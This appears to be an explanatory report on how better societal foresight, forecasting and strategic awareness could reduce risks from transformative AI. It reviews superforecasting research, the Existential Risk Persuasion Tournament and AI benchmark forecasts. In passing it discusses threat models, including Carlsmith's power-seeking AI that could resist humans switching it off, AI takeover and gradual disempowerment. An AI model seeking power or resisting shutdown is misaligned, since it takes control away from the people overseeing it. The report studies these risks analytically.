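# Improving civilisational foresight and strategic awareness to reduce the risks from transformative AI

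## What are civilisational foresight and strategic awareness?

Civilisational foresight is the ability of a society as a whole to anticipate what may happen and prepare for it. Strategic awareness is an accurate picture of the present situation, where it is likely to lead, where it could change course and what options are available. Both ideas apply to any large danger, but several researchers now stress their importance for artificial intelligence in particular. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series of essays from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, starts from the claim that humanity does not know what it is doing with AI, and that its foresight is very limited while progress keeps getting faster. The proposal that better foresight would reduce the danger depends on several terms that people use loosely, starting with "transformative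 AI".

### Transformative AI and existential risk

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) set out the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and defined it by impact. A system could therefore count as transformative while lacking many human abilities, if it was good enough in a few important fields.

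He also offered a definition that is easier to check, which AI could meet in any of three ways. AI could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of the transition.

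Even so, Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who met the short definition of the term misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that it is far from obvious what would count as a change "comparable to the industrial revolution". Two people whose estimates of the probability of transformative AI by 2035 differ by twenty percentage points may simply have different thresholds in mind.

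An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) lists four forms: early extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature future with irreparable flaws, and ruin after a promising start. The word "early" matters because, as *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves) notes, the heat death of the universe will eventually cause human extinction anyway.

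On this definition, people can survive an existential catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines a case in which AI systems permanently take power from humans. Carlsmith first put the chance of this by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. The interest in foresight comes from the fact that nobody gets a second attempt after such a loss.

### Foresight as a property of a society

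The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Thinking About Tomorrow*, a handbook from a unit in the Singapore prime minister's office, defines foresight as the ability to consider and plan for the future, and applies the word to both people and organisations. Applying it to a whole civilisation needs further argument, which Sandberg (2025) provides in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*. He distinguishes traits that a group has because most of its members have them from traits that only the group can have. He gives the example of science, where individual researchers are biased and make mistakes, but the routines of the scientific community slowly remove the mistakes.

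A civilisation can also lack foresight when many of its members have it. For example, thousands of people in a country may expect a flood, but the country still lacks foresight if nothing connects them to the people who build the dykes.

Sandberg concedes that humanity may not yet coordinate enough to count as a single civilisation. He calls its present capacity for autonomous action questionable, since no institution has much control over what states collectively do. But he also cites cases where coordination changed the world's course, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. For most purposes, it is enough to define civilisational foresight as whatever a society's institutions, press, markets and treaties jointly enable it to anticipate and prepare for.

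Strategic awareness means understanding the present and where it might lead but, unlike foresight, not preparing for it. The essay on tools for strategic awareness in Forethought's *Design sketches* series (2026) describes a world heading towards advanced AI with very little understanding of its exact trajectory, the key branch points or the options it will have. For a government, strategic awareness would include knowing what the best AI systems can already do inside the companies that built them, and how fast that is changing. A branch point might be a company's decision to let AI systems run most of its research, and the government's options might include an inspection or a treaty, both of which take time to arrange.

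"Strategic awareness" also has an unrelated meaning in the AI literature. Carlsmith calls an AI system strategically aware if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the world. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from switching it off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, isn't strategically aware in this sense because its models only cover the game of Go. Carlsmith's term describes one of the properties that together could make an AI system dangerous, whereas this report uses it to describe a society.

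### Four activities

People often lump several kinds of work together as "prediction", although they need different skills and go wrong in different ways.

Monitoring means tracking what is already the case. An example would be a public count, updated each quarter, of the computing power in every large AI data centre. The hard part is choosing in advance what to watch. *Artificial Canaries*, a book chapter on early warning signs in AI, proposes asking experts to identify milestones on the way to a harmful or transformative application and to map how they depend on one another.

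In judgmental forecasting, a person or a machine assigns a probability to a well-defined future event and is scored once the outcome is known. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that a parliament will pass a given AI bill before the end of next year. A superforecaster is a person selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Much of the work is in writing questions that can be scored. Nobody could score an answer to "How good will British AI be in two years?", so a forecaster has to replace it with narrower questions, each of which leaves out something the asker cared about.

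Scenario planning tests plans against several possible futures, without claiming that any one of them will occur. A health ministry might test its plan for training radiologists against a future in which AI diagnosis stalls, another in which it becomes very cheap, and another in which a scandal turns patients against it. The ministry can then see in which futures the plan would fail badly, which is useful even without estimating how likely each future is.

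Interpretation means working out what actors are doing and why. If an AI company calls for strict licensing, for example, an analyst would want to know which of its rivals could afford a licence before taking the call as a sign of alarm. Investigative journalists and intelligence analysts do this kind of work professionally, and call it open-source intelligence when it relies on public material. Forethought acknowledges that it is easy to come up with plausible theories about motives, and that public information sometimes cannot settle which is correct.

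An auditor can check a count of data centres, and anyone can compare a forecast with what happens. A scenario set in 2030 is harder to judge, because nobody can compare it with events until then, and it may improve planning even if it never happens. A theory about a company's motives may never be confirmed.

People disagree about how much forecasting can predict. The Centre for Strategic Futures holds that prediction works where patterns are stable, as with electricity demand, and that foresight is needed where they break. It draws on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can measure the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they can specify neither the probabilities nor the outcomes. The Centre thinks much modern planning mistakes uncertainty for risk. Transformative AI looks like a good candidate for Knight's uncertainty, in which case a figure such as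 "30% by 2035" would be falsely precise.

Carlsmith has some sympathy with this but replies that people who try to influence the future are betting on what will happen, whether or not they state the odds. A ministry that spends nothing on preparing for an event has in effect treated it as unlikely. Karnofsky argued similarly in 2016. He likened the arrival of transformative AI to developments that are nearly impossible to forecast, but still gave it at least a 10% chance within twenty years, because that was enough to affect where money should go. This reply shows that every plan implies some probability, but not that an explicit probability is any better. Establishing that requires checking forecasts against outcomes.

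### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score: the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. With N questions, forecasts p and outcomes o, the formula is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Squaring the error penalises confident mistakes heavily. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so a person who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

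It also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she rounds up to 1, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. No other forecast has a better expected score than 0.7.

The score has limits that matter for AI. It compares forecasters fairly only when they answer the same questions, since anyone can score well on easy ones. Rare disasters are a bigger problem. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 5%, and it does not happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.0025. That difference is too small to show who was right, although a fivefold difference in probability could reasonably change a government's budget. Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if it does not happen.

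Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is valuable, but it is easy to achieve if it is the only goal.

In a town where it rains on 60 days out of 200, one forecaster says "30%" every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but after the first day people learn nothing more from her about whether to carry an umbrella. A colleague says "90%" on 50 of the days, of which 45 turn out wet, and "10%" on the other 150, of which 15 do. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts separate the days when rain is likely from those when it isn't. Her Brier score is 0.21 and his is 0.09. Similarly, someone who gives every announced AI breakthrough the historical average chance of working may be calibrated for years without helping anyone tell which one to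 prepare for.

### From seeing to acting

Even the second forecaster helps people stay dry only if they hear him and take an umbrella. Responding to a fact about the world takes five steps: observing, judging, sharing, deciding and acting. Sandberg describes the history of environmental protection in nearly this order. Individual scientists noticed certain risks, activists and intellectuals brought them into public debate, national and international organisations deliberated, and laws, treaties and funded projects followed.

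In the case of AI, a tester might find that a new model can break into computer networks without help. An analyst then judges how likely criminals are to have a similar model within a year. A minister or company board has to receive this information and decide how to respond, and an agency or engineering team has to carry out the decision. If any of these steps fails, the others do nothing to reduce that particular danger. If the company doesn't give the tester access to the model, the analyst has to guess. If the analysis stays in a confidential memo, the minister can't use it, and if the agency has no staff, it can't carry out her decision.

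As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each of the five links works 80% of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then works about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and perfecting the judgement link raises that to 41%. If decision-makers instead respond to only one warning in ten, with the other links still at 80%, the chain works about 4% of the time, and perfect judgement raises that only to about 5%. Real links are not independent, and a finding that nobody uses this year may be useful next year. Still, the example suggests that money spent on better forecasts may be wasted when the weak link is elsewhere.

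Uptake is the extent to which a forecast or warning changes what a decision-maker does. It is harder to measure than accuracy because it depends on what the decision-maker would have done without the forecast or warning, which nobody observes. A minister may cite a forecast to support a policy she had already chosen, or act on one without ever mentioning it.

### Differential development and AI for epistemics

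Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. Ideally, for example, software that finds and repairs security flaws would be widely used before software that exploits them. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies the idea within AI by recommending faster development of particular applications, including tools that help people anticipate and plan for new challenges and tools that help groups with different interests work together.

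"AI for epistemics" means AI systems built to help people find out what is true or likely, including forecasting tools. Epistemics here means how people come to know things. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that AI capable of automating nearly all economically relevant work would also greatly affect how researchers discover facts, how forecasts are made and how information spreads. If so, AI will reshape a society's foresight even if nobody plans for it.

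The category is wider than forecasting. Forethought places its forecasting, scenario and open-source intelligence tools alongside others that would trace where a claim came from or track how reliable a speaker has been. This makes sense because people need to trust a forecast before they will act on it. Building such tools early would be differential development, provided that they are protective. Forethought's best guess is that tools for strategic awareness would do more good than harm, but it accepts that they could empower bad actors as much as society at large, or more.

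## Why might better foresight reduce the risks from transformative AI?

People can walk into a disaster that none of them wanted, because they misjudged their situation. If some AI disasters would come about in this way, then giving the people in charge a truer picture beforehand should make those disasters less likely. Advocates of foresight put the point in different ways, but their argument needs five premises:

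1. People will have to make large choices about AI that are hard to reverse.
2. Some of the possible bad outcomes would be errors, which the people whose choices caused them did not want.
3. Better information would prevent some of these errors.
4. People can improve the information before they have to choose.
5. The people who choose will use it.

Most people who expect transformative AI would agree that companies will face large choices about which systems to release, and governments about how much authority to give them. Whether and when AI will become powerful enough to force these choices is less certain, but forecasts of AI progress provide some evidence. It is harder to show that some disasters would be mistakes, because this depends on the motives of those involved. The most useful evidence is whether companies and governments still go ahead once they know about a risk, since those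 that do aren't acting out of ignorance.

Whether information would prevent an error depends on the decision, and simple arithmetic shows when it would. The record of past AI forecasts, outsiders' access to AI companies and the skill of AI forecasting systems all help show whether the information can improve in time. Governments have had foresight units and official warnings for decades, and how often these changed a decision suggests whether anyone will use better information.

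Several of the premises are easy to accept because they are qualified with "some", but together they show only that better foresight would reduce the risk by some amount, which might be tiny. To justify spending much money or talent on foresight, advocates also have to show that avoidable errors account for a large share of the risk.

### How the argument developed

Bostrom made part of the argument in 2002, in a passage that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes. He considered a slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values, and thought that this might take a long time but that choices made soon could make it inevitable.

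In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom recommended strategic analysis and capacity-building. Strategic analysis was largely a search for "crucial considerations", facts or arguments that would overturn a person's view of what to work on. For example, somebody might spend ten years helping democracies build advanced AI first, and then learn that the race itself was the main danger. Capacity-building meant gathering the people, money and institutions that could act on such a discovery. He thought the analysis was especially valuable because people were often unsure whether a given change, such as faster progress, would be good or bad.

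In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord described a period, beginning with nuclear weapons, in which humanity's power to destroy itself has outgrown its wisdom in handling that power. To catch up, humanity would have to improve its foresight, among other things.

By 2024, language models had improved enough for people to suggest that AI itself could supply some of the foresight. Benjamin Todd (2024), in *Project idea*, credits the suggestion to Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI. Todd argues that deploying AI will require extremely hard judgement calls, such as how likely it is that a given system does not pursue the goals its makers intended (that is, that it is not aligned). People may have to make these calls in a hurry, especially if a century of technological progress arrives in under five years. He thinks that making them slightly better could be "worth a huge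 amount" in almost any future. He also suggests giving political leaders a free version of an AI foresight tool early, so they are already using it when a big decision about AI regulation comes up.

Shulman made his case with the example of COVID-19 in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Local officials in Wuhan may have tried to slow the news from reaching their superiors, because a panic could have hurt their careers. The American disease-control agency botched its own test while preventing others from testing. European countries haggled over the price of vaccines and, by his reckoning, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. At each step, he argues, a trusted AI adviser could have told the decision-maker what was likely to happen and how it would affect their career or re-election. He puts the damage from the pandemic at over $10 trillion, and thinks that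 spending $100 billion in one year to block a pandemic in the next would be a good deal.

I find this example less favourable to foresight than it first looks.

Shulman acknowledges that it was common knowledge that large pandemics had happened before and would probably happen again, and that experts had often named coronaviruses as a likely cause. Governments had this forecast but did not pay for the precautions. Some of the later failures also look more like self-protection than ignorance. Shulman argues that trusted advice would change officials' incentives, because they could point to it if they followed it and things went wrong, and would look worse to voters if they ignored it. If he is right, much of the benefit would come from everybody trusting the adviser, and less from the adviser knowing things that experts did not.

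In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain why the choices would be so hard. They expect the total research effort of AI systems to grow so fast, once it rivals that of humans, that a century of technological progress could take less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would not think or meet any faster, so it would be like living through the century at normal speed while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

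Such a period would bring many hard-to-reverse decisions, including how to prevent an AI takeover, how to control new weapons, what rights to give digital beings and who may claim resources in space. Some problems will arrive before there is aligned AI far more capable than humans to help solve them, and treaties and institutions take years to set up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that other work, such as the search for new drugs, can wait for such AI. They favour general improvements in decision-making because these help with many problems at once, including unforeseen ones. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a "trigger point", such as the moment when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that leaders do not get used to each small step and never react.

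They acknowledge that their thought experiment also raises a difficulty for foresight, because many of the big developments after 1925 were nowhere near foreseeable, even for somebody trying hard. This weakens the case for predicting particular inventions more than the case for helping leaders understand and respond to surprises. But leaders may not want the help. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that government officials can already consult impartial experts, yet choose their advisers largely by acquaintance, loyalty and ideology.

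In the introduction to *Design sketches*, Forethought hopes that if people fail, they will fail because the problem was too hard, and not because of "unforced errors" (a tennis term for mistakes a player makes without pressure from the opponent). Forethought doesn't promise that a well-informed world would succeed, and it expects deep disagreements about values to remain.

### What a piece of information is worth

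The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something first. It can be zero even when the information is true and important. If a minister would sign a bill whatever an inquiry found, the inquiry has no value for that decision.

Suppose a company has built an AI system with a 20% chance of being dangerous. Deploying a dangerous system causes a loss of 100, deploying a safe one causes no loss, and delaying causes a loss of 10 in either case. Without further information, deploying has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the company does better to delay and lose 10.

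Now suppose the company can first run a test that flags 90% of dangerous systems, but also 20% of safe ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the system is dangerous and the test gives this result | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Probability that the system is safe and the test gives this result | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Total probability of this result | 0.34 | 0.66 |
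| Chance of danger, given this result | 53% | 3% |
| Expected loss from deploying | 52.9 | 3.0 |
| Better choice | Delay, and lose 10 | Deploy |

The company delays after an alarm and otherwise deploys. Its expected loss is now 0.34 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.4, so the test is worth 10 − 5.4 = 4.6. A perfect test would be worth 8, because the company would delay only when the system was dangerous. If the company follows the imperfect test only half the time, and otherwise delays as it would have without the test, the value falls to 2.3.

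In this case the test makes a catastrophe more likely, because the company would always delay without it but deploys a dangerous system 2% of the time with it. The gain comes from the safe systems that the company no longer holds back. For a company that would otherwise have deployed, the test cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 2% and the expected loss from 20 to 5.4. So information reduces the danger most when the decision-maker would otherwise have taken too much risk. When the decision-maker was already cautious, good information may mainly make them more willing to go ahead.

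The same test can be worthless when the starting probability is lower. If the system has only a 2% chance of being dangerous, deploying has an expected loss of 2, so the company would deploy without the test. An alarm raises the chance of danger to only about 8.4%, because most alarms now come from safe systems. Deploying then has an expected loss of 8.4, which is still less than the loss of 10 from delaying, so the company deploys whether or not the test raises an alarm.

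If the managers instead believe the chance is 2% when the best evidence supports 20%, they will ignore the alarm and deploy, and their reasoning will be correct given what they believe. They need either a much more reliable test or a better idea of how common such dangers are. This is one reason to want forecasting as well as testing, since a company that badly underestimates the risk may dismiss a warning that ought to change its mind.

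The example also depends on delay being possible and the test arriving in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of an "evidence dilemma", in which people who wait until they are certain that AI will cause very rapid change have no time left to prepare. They compare this to buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. Where a precaution is cheap, taking it now may be better than paying for more research into whether it is necessary.

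### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power, a risk they call gradual disempowerment. Testing one system at a time would do little about this risk, because no single system poses it.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order. If AI takes over most of this work, people lose their wages and also their leverage over companies and governments. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and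 can more easily ignore them.

Losses in one area would make losses elsewhere more likely. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against restrictions, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to resist that lobbying. Some remedies would reduce one loss but cause another. If the state supported everyone out of the profits from AI, for instance, people would have an income, but it would come from a state that no longer depended on them.

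Forethought gives gradual disempowerment as an example of a failure that is very difficult to notice and stop without strategic awareness. One reason is that GDP could rise, crime could fall and public services could improve while people's influence over all of them shrank. Another is that nobody has lived in a society that did not need human work, so people may not realise how much this need protects them. *Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a process with no obvious moment at which to raise the alarm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, and as something that no single agent causes through one defining event.

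People would also have to notice early that they were losing influence, which may be less obvious than a sudden attack by an AI system. Votes, strikes and protests become weaker as states and companies need people less, so a late warning might reach people who could no longer do much about it.

For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence directly. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Other possible measures are how much popular culture comes from AI and how complex legislation has become, since people can't easily influence laws they can't understand. Kulveit and colleagues also want investment in forecasting tools such as conditional prediction markets, in which traders bet on what would happen if a government adopted a particular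 policy.

None of these measures would be easy to interpret. A minister who relies on AI briefings might be better informed than her predecessors, or she might be approving whatever the system recommends, and the number of briefings would be the same in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helping people and displacing their influence as an open research question. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario itself, along with a related account, and points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for twenty years, people would have much longer to notice what was happening and adapt.

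### Errors or incentives?

Noticing a risk might not be enough to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues think people would "not necessarily" see what was happening and coordinate to prevent it. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions may lose to a competitor that doesn't. A country that gives up some of the economic benefits of AI may become weaker than its neighbours. Rules that limit AI would also sacrifice some of its value, and the more value they sacrificed, the more people would gain by evading them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps.

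Gradual disempowerment is a strong example both for the value of foresight and for the rival view that AI disasters would come mainly from incentives and conflict. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Critch and Russell (2023) in which companies automate so that they can trade faster with other automated companies, and eventually form a closed network that has no commercial reason to protect human well-being. People fail to agree on when to slow down, or by how much. Critch and Russell conclude that preventing this would take both regulatory foresight and coordination.

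In Forethought's 2024 essay on AI for epistemics, Lukas Finnveden attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to unforced errors, because he thinks the vast majority of powerful people do not want a takeover but many of them underestimate the danger. He says his probability of a takeover would fall by more than half if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

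This estimate is one person's judgement, and it is better read as a guess at the most that foresight could achieve than as a forecast of what a particular tool would do. Finnveden imagines a world in which people already hold accurate beliefs. That is a much bigger change than giving them accurate information, and he says that political and self-serving incentives distort people's beliefs today. A world in which leaders judged AI risk well would probably also have more competent institutions, which might account for some of the extra safety.

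A company may also knowingly risk an outcome it does not want. In the worked example, the company bore the whole loss from a catastrophe. Suppose instead that it would bear only 10 of the 100 and other people would bear the rest. After an alarm, the company's expected loss from deploying is about 5.3, which is less than the 10 it would lose by delaying. It therefore deploys despite the alarm, and the total expected loss is 20 with or without the test.

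Suppose that a liability law makes the company bear 25 of the 100. Without the test, the company's expected loss from deploying is 5, so it still deploys. After an alarm, its expected loss rises to about 13, so it delays. The total expected loss falls from 20 to 5.4, which neither the law nor the test would have achieved alone. If the company had to bear more than 50, it would delay even without the test. Information therefore prevents the most harm when decision-makers bear enough of the loss to act on a warning, but not enough to be cautious without one. Nobody knows how many of the important decisions about AI meet both conditions.

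Competition can have the same effect as a lack of liability. If a pause would hand the market to a rival, a company might lose 60 by delaying instead of 10. Even a company that bore the full loss of 100 would then deploy after an alarm, because its expected loss from deploying would be 52.9, which is less than 60. But if both companies saw the alarm, and each could check that the other had paused, the loss from delaying might be small again. This is why Forethought wants its coordination tools to include automated negotiation and treaty verification. It accepts that local incentives can prevent groups from reaching outcomes that would benefit all of them.

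Information could also make people less eager to compete. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to create so much wealth that a guaranteed 80% of it would be far better than an 80% chance of everything. Leaders who understood this might care more about managing the transition safely and less about winning. However, they would have to trust each other's promises, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit are very hard to make credible.

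An agreement of this kind may depend on neither side knowing who will win. The United States and China could agree now to share the benefits because neither can be sure of winning, but once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign. A reliable forecast of the winner could therefore prevent a deal, although a forecast that someone will soon win, without identifying who, might encourage both sides to negotiate while they still can.

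Some people might cause a disaster on purpose. Someone who used AI to take control of a country would not be making a mistake from their own point of view, and better forecasts might help them do it. Foresight would reduce this danger only if it helped other people stop them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think stopping them would be easiest early on, while almost everyone in the United States might still agree that no small group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain, the likely winners will have more reason to oppose limits.

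In Shulman's interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, raised a version of this objection, suggesting that politics is about power and that an opposition party might ask its AI adviser how to slow down a vaccine before an election. Shulman replied that such tactics usually work because voters blame the wrong people. If even 5% of voters took reliable advice about who was responsible and voted accordingly, sabotage could become a losing strategy. This is a plausible way for information to change incentives as well as beliefs, but it only protects people who can punish those in power. People in other countries may face the same risk from a government's AI systems but cannot vote that government out.

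## How well have people foreseen the progress and effects of AI?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, but researchers can check how well people predicted the last few years of AI, and whether selection, training and teamwork improve forecasts. The best evidence that forecasting can improve comes from research on predicting world politics, which began with the finding that experts did poorly.

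In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple statistical rules.

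### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament to find better forecasting methods. Five university teams submitted daily probabilities on questions such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a given date. Most questions resolved within a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them.

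The team randomly assigned some volunteers to a course in probability that took less than an hour. It taught them, among other things, to start with how often similar events had happened before. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) found that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of the four years.

The team also randomly assigned some people to groups, where they could share information and criticise each other's reasoning. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner say that groups were on average 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

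After that year, the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them together in small teams. Their scores improved, although many people had expected them to fall back towards the average, as lucky scores do. Mellers and colleagues later found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. It is hard to say how much of this was talent, because the project chose these people for their scores and then gave them excellent teammates.

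The last step was to combine the forecasts. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then pushed the average away from 50%. To see why this helps, suppose that several people each say 70%, but for different reasons. Somebody who knew all their reasons would usually be more confident than any of them. One formula for the adjustment is

adjusted p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

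With a = 2, the adjustment raises an average forecast of 70% to about 84%. But if all the forecasters had relied on the same newspaper article, the adjustment would only make the combined forecast overconfident.

According to Tetlock and Gardner, the combined forecasts beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then stopped funding the other teams.

It is much less certain that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts, who could read classified material, by about 30%, as people often claim. The figure compares the project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market in which the analysts traded. Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, point out that the analysts' market had few trades, and that the project's own prediction market did only about as well as theirs. Some of the 30% may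 therefore come from the method of combining forecasts rather than from the forecasters. It is still impressive that amateurs with public information came close to the analysts, but the result doesn't show that intelligence agencies should replace their analysts.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, tried to apply these methods to the largest risks. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, split almost evenly between superforecasters and experts on risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the superforecasters as having been accurate over short time horizons, a qualification that turned out to be important.

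Participants in the tournament first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments and revised their answers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers also rewarded people for written arguments that made other participants more accurate. They hoped that months of paid, careful argument would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together.

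In a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity, experts and superforecasters barely changed their estimates. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk in the tournament.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on hard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

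| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each row were a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score would be about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 a person would get by answering 50% every time. That comparison is rather harsh, because three of the questions required forecasters to predict a score, which could take many values. The four misses are also not independent, since the same improvement in language models caused all of them, but they all went in the same direction.

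Other forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2021, a group of paid forecasters predicted that the best score on the MATH benchmark would be about 13% in summer 2022. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reported that it was 50%.

The tournament's forecasters greatly underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, which suggests that people should not simply shift all their forecasts about new technology towards faster change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, far below the 0.32 million that the median superforecaster had expected and the median expert's 0.60 million.

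Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individually they didn't beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which makes the no-change rule look better than it is. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

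The institute had hoped to use forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions to judge whose long-term views to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had all given high estimates of extinction risk, or all low ones, that would have been some evidence about the risk itself. But the institute found that the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

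### The expert panel

Since 2025, the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. By asking the same people repeatedly, the institute can see how their views change and look for individuals who are consistently right about AI. Disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and most experts expect much less from AI than the leaders of AI companies do.

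The early results repeat the pattern from the tournament. In a survey in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in a very hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

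A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five where the experts expected about two. Earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one. The experts underestimated the score, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence about AI's progress in general.

A later survey gives better evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete with an 80% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)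 notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

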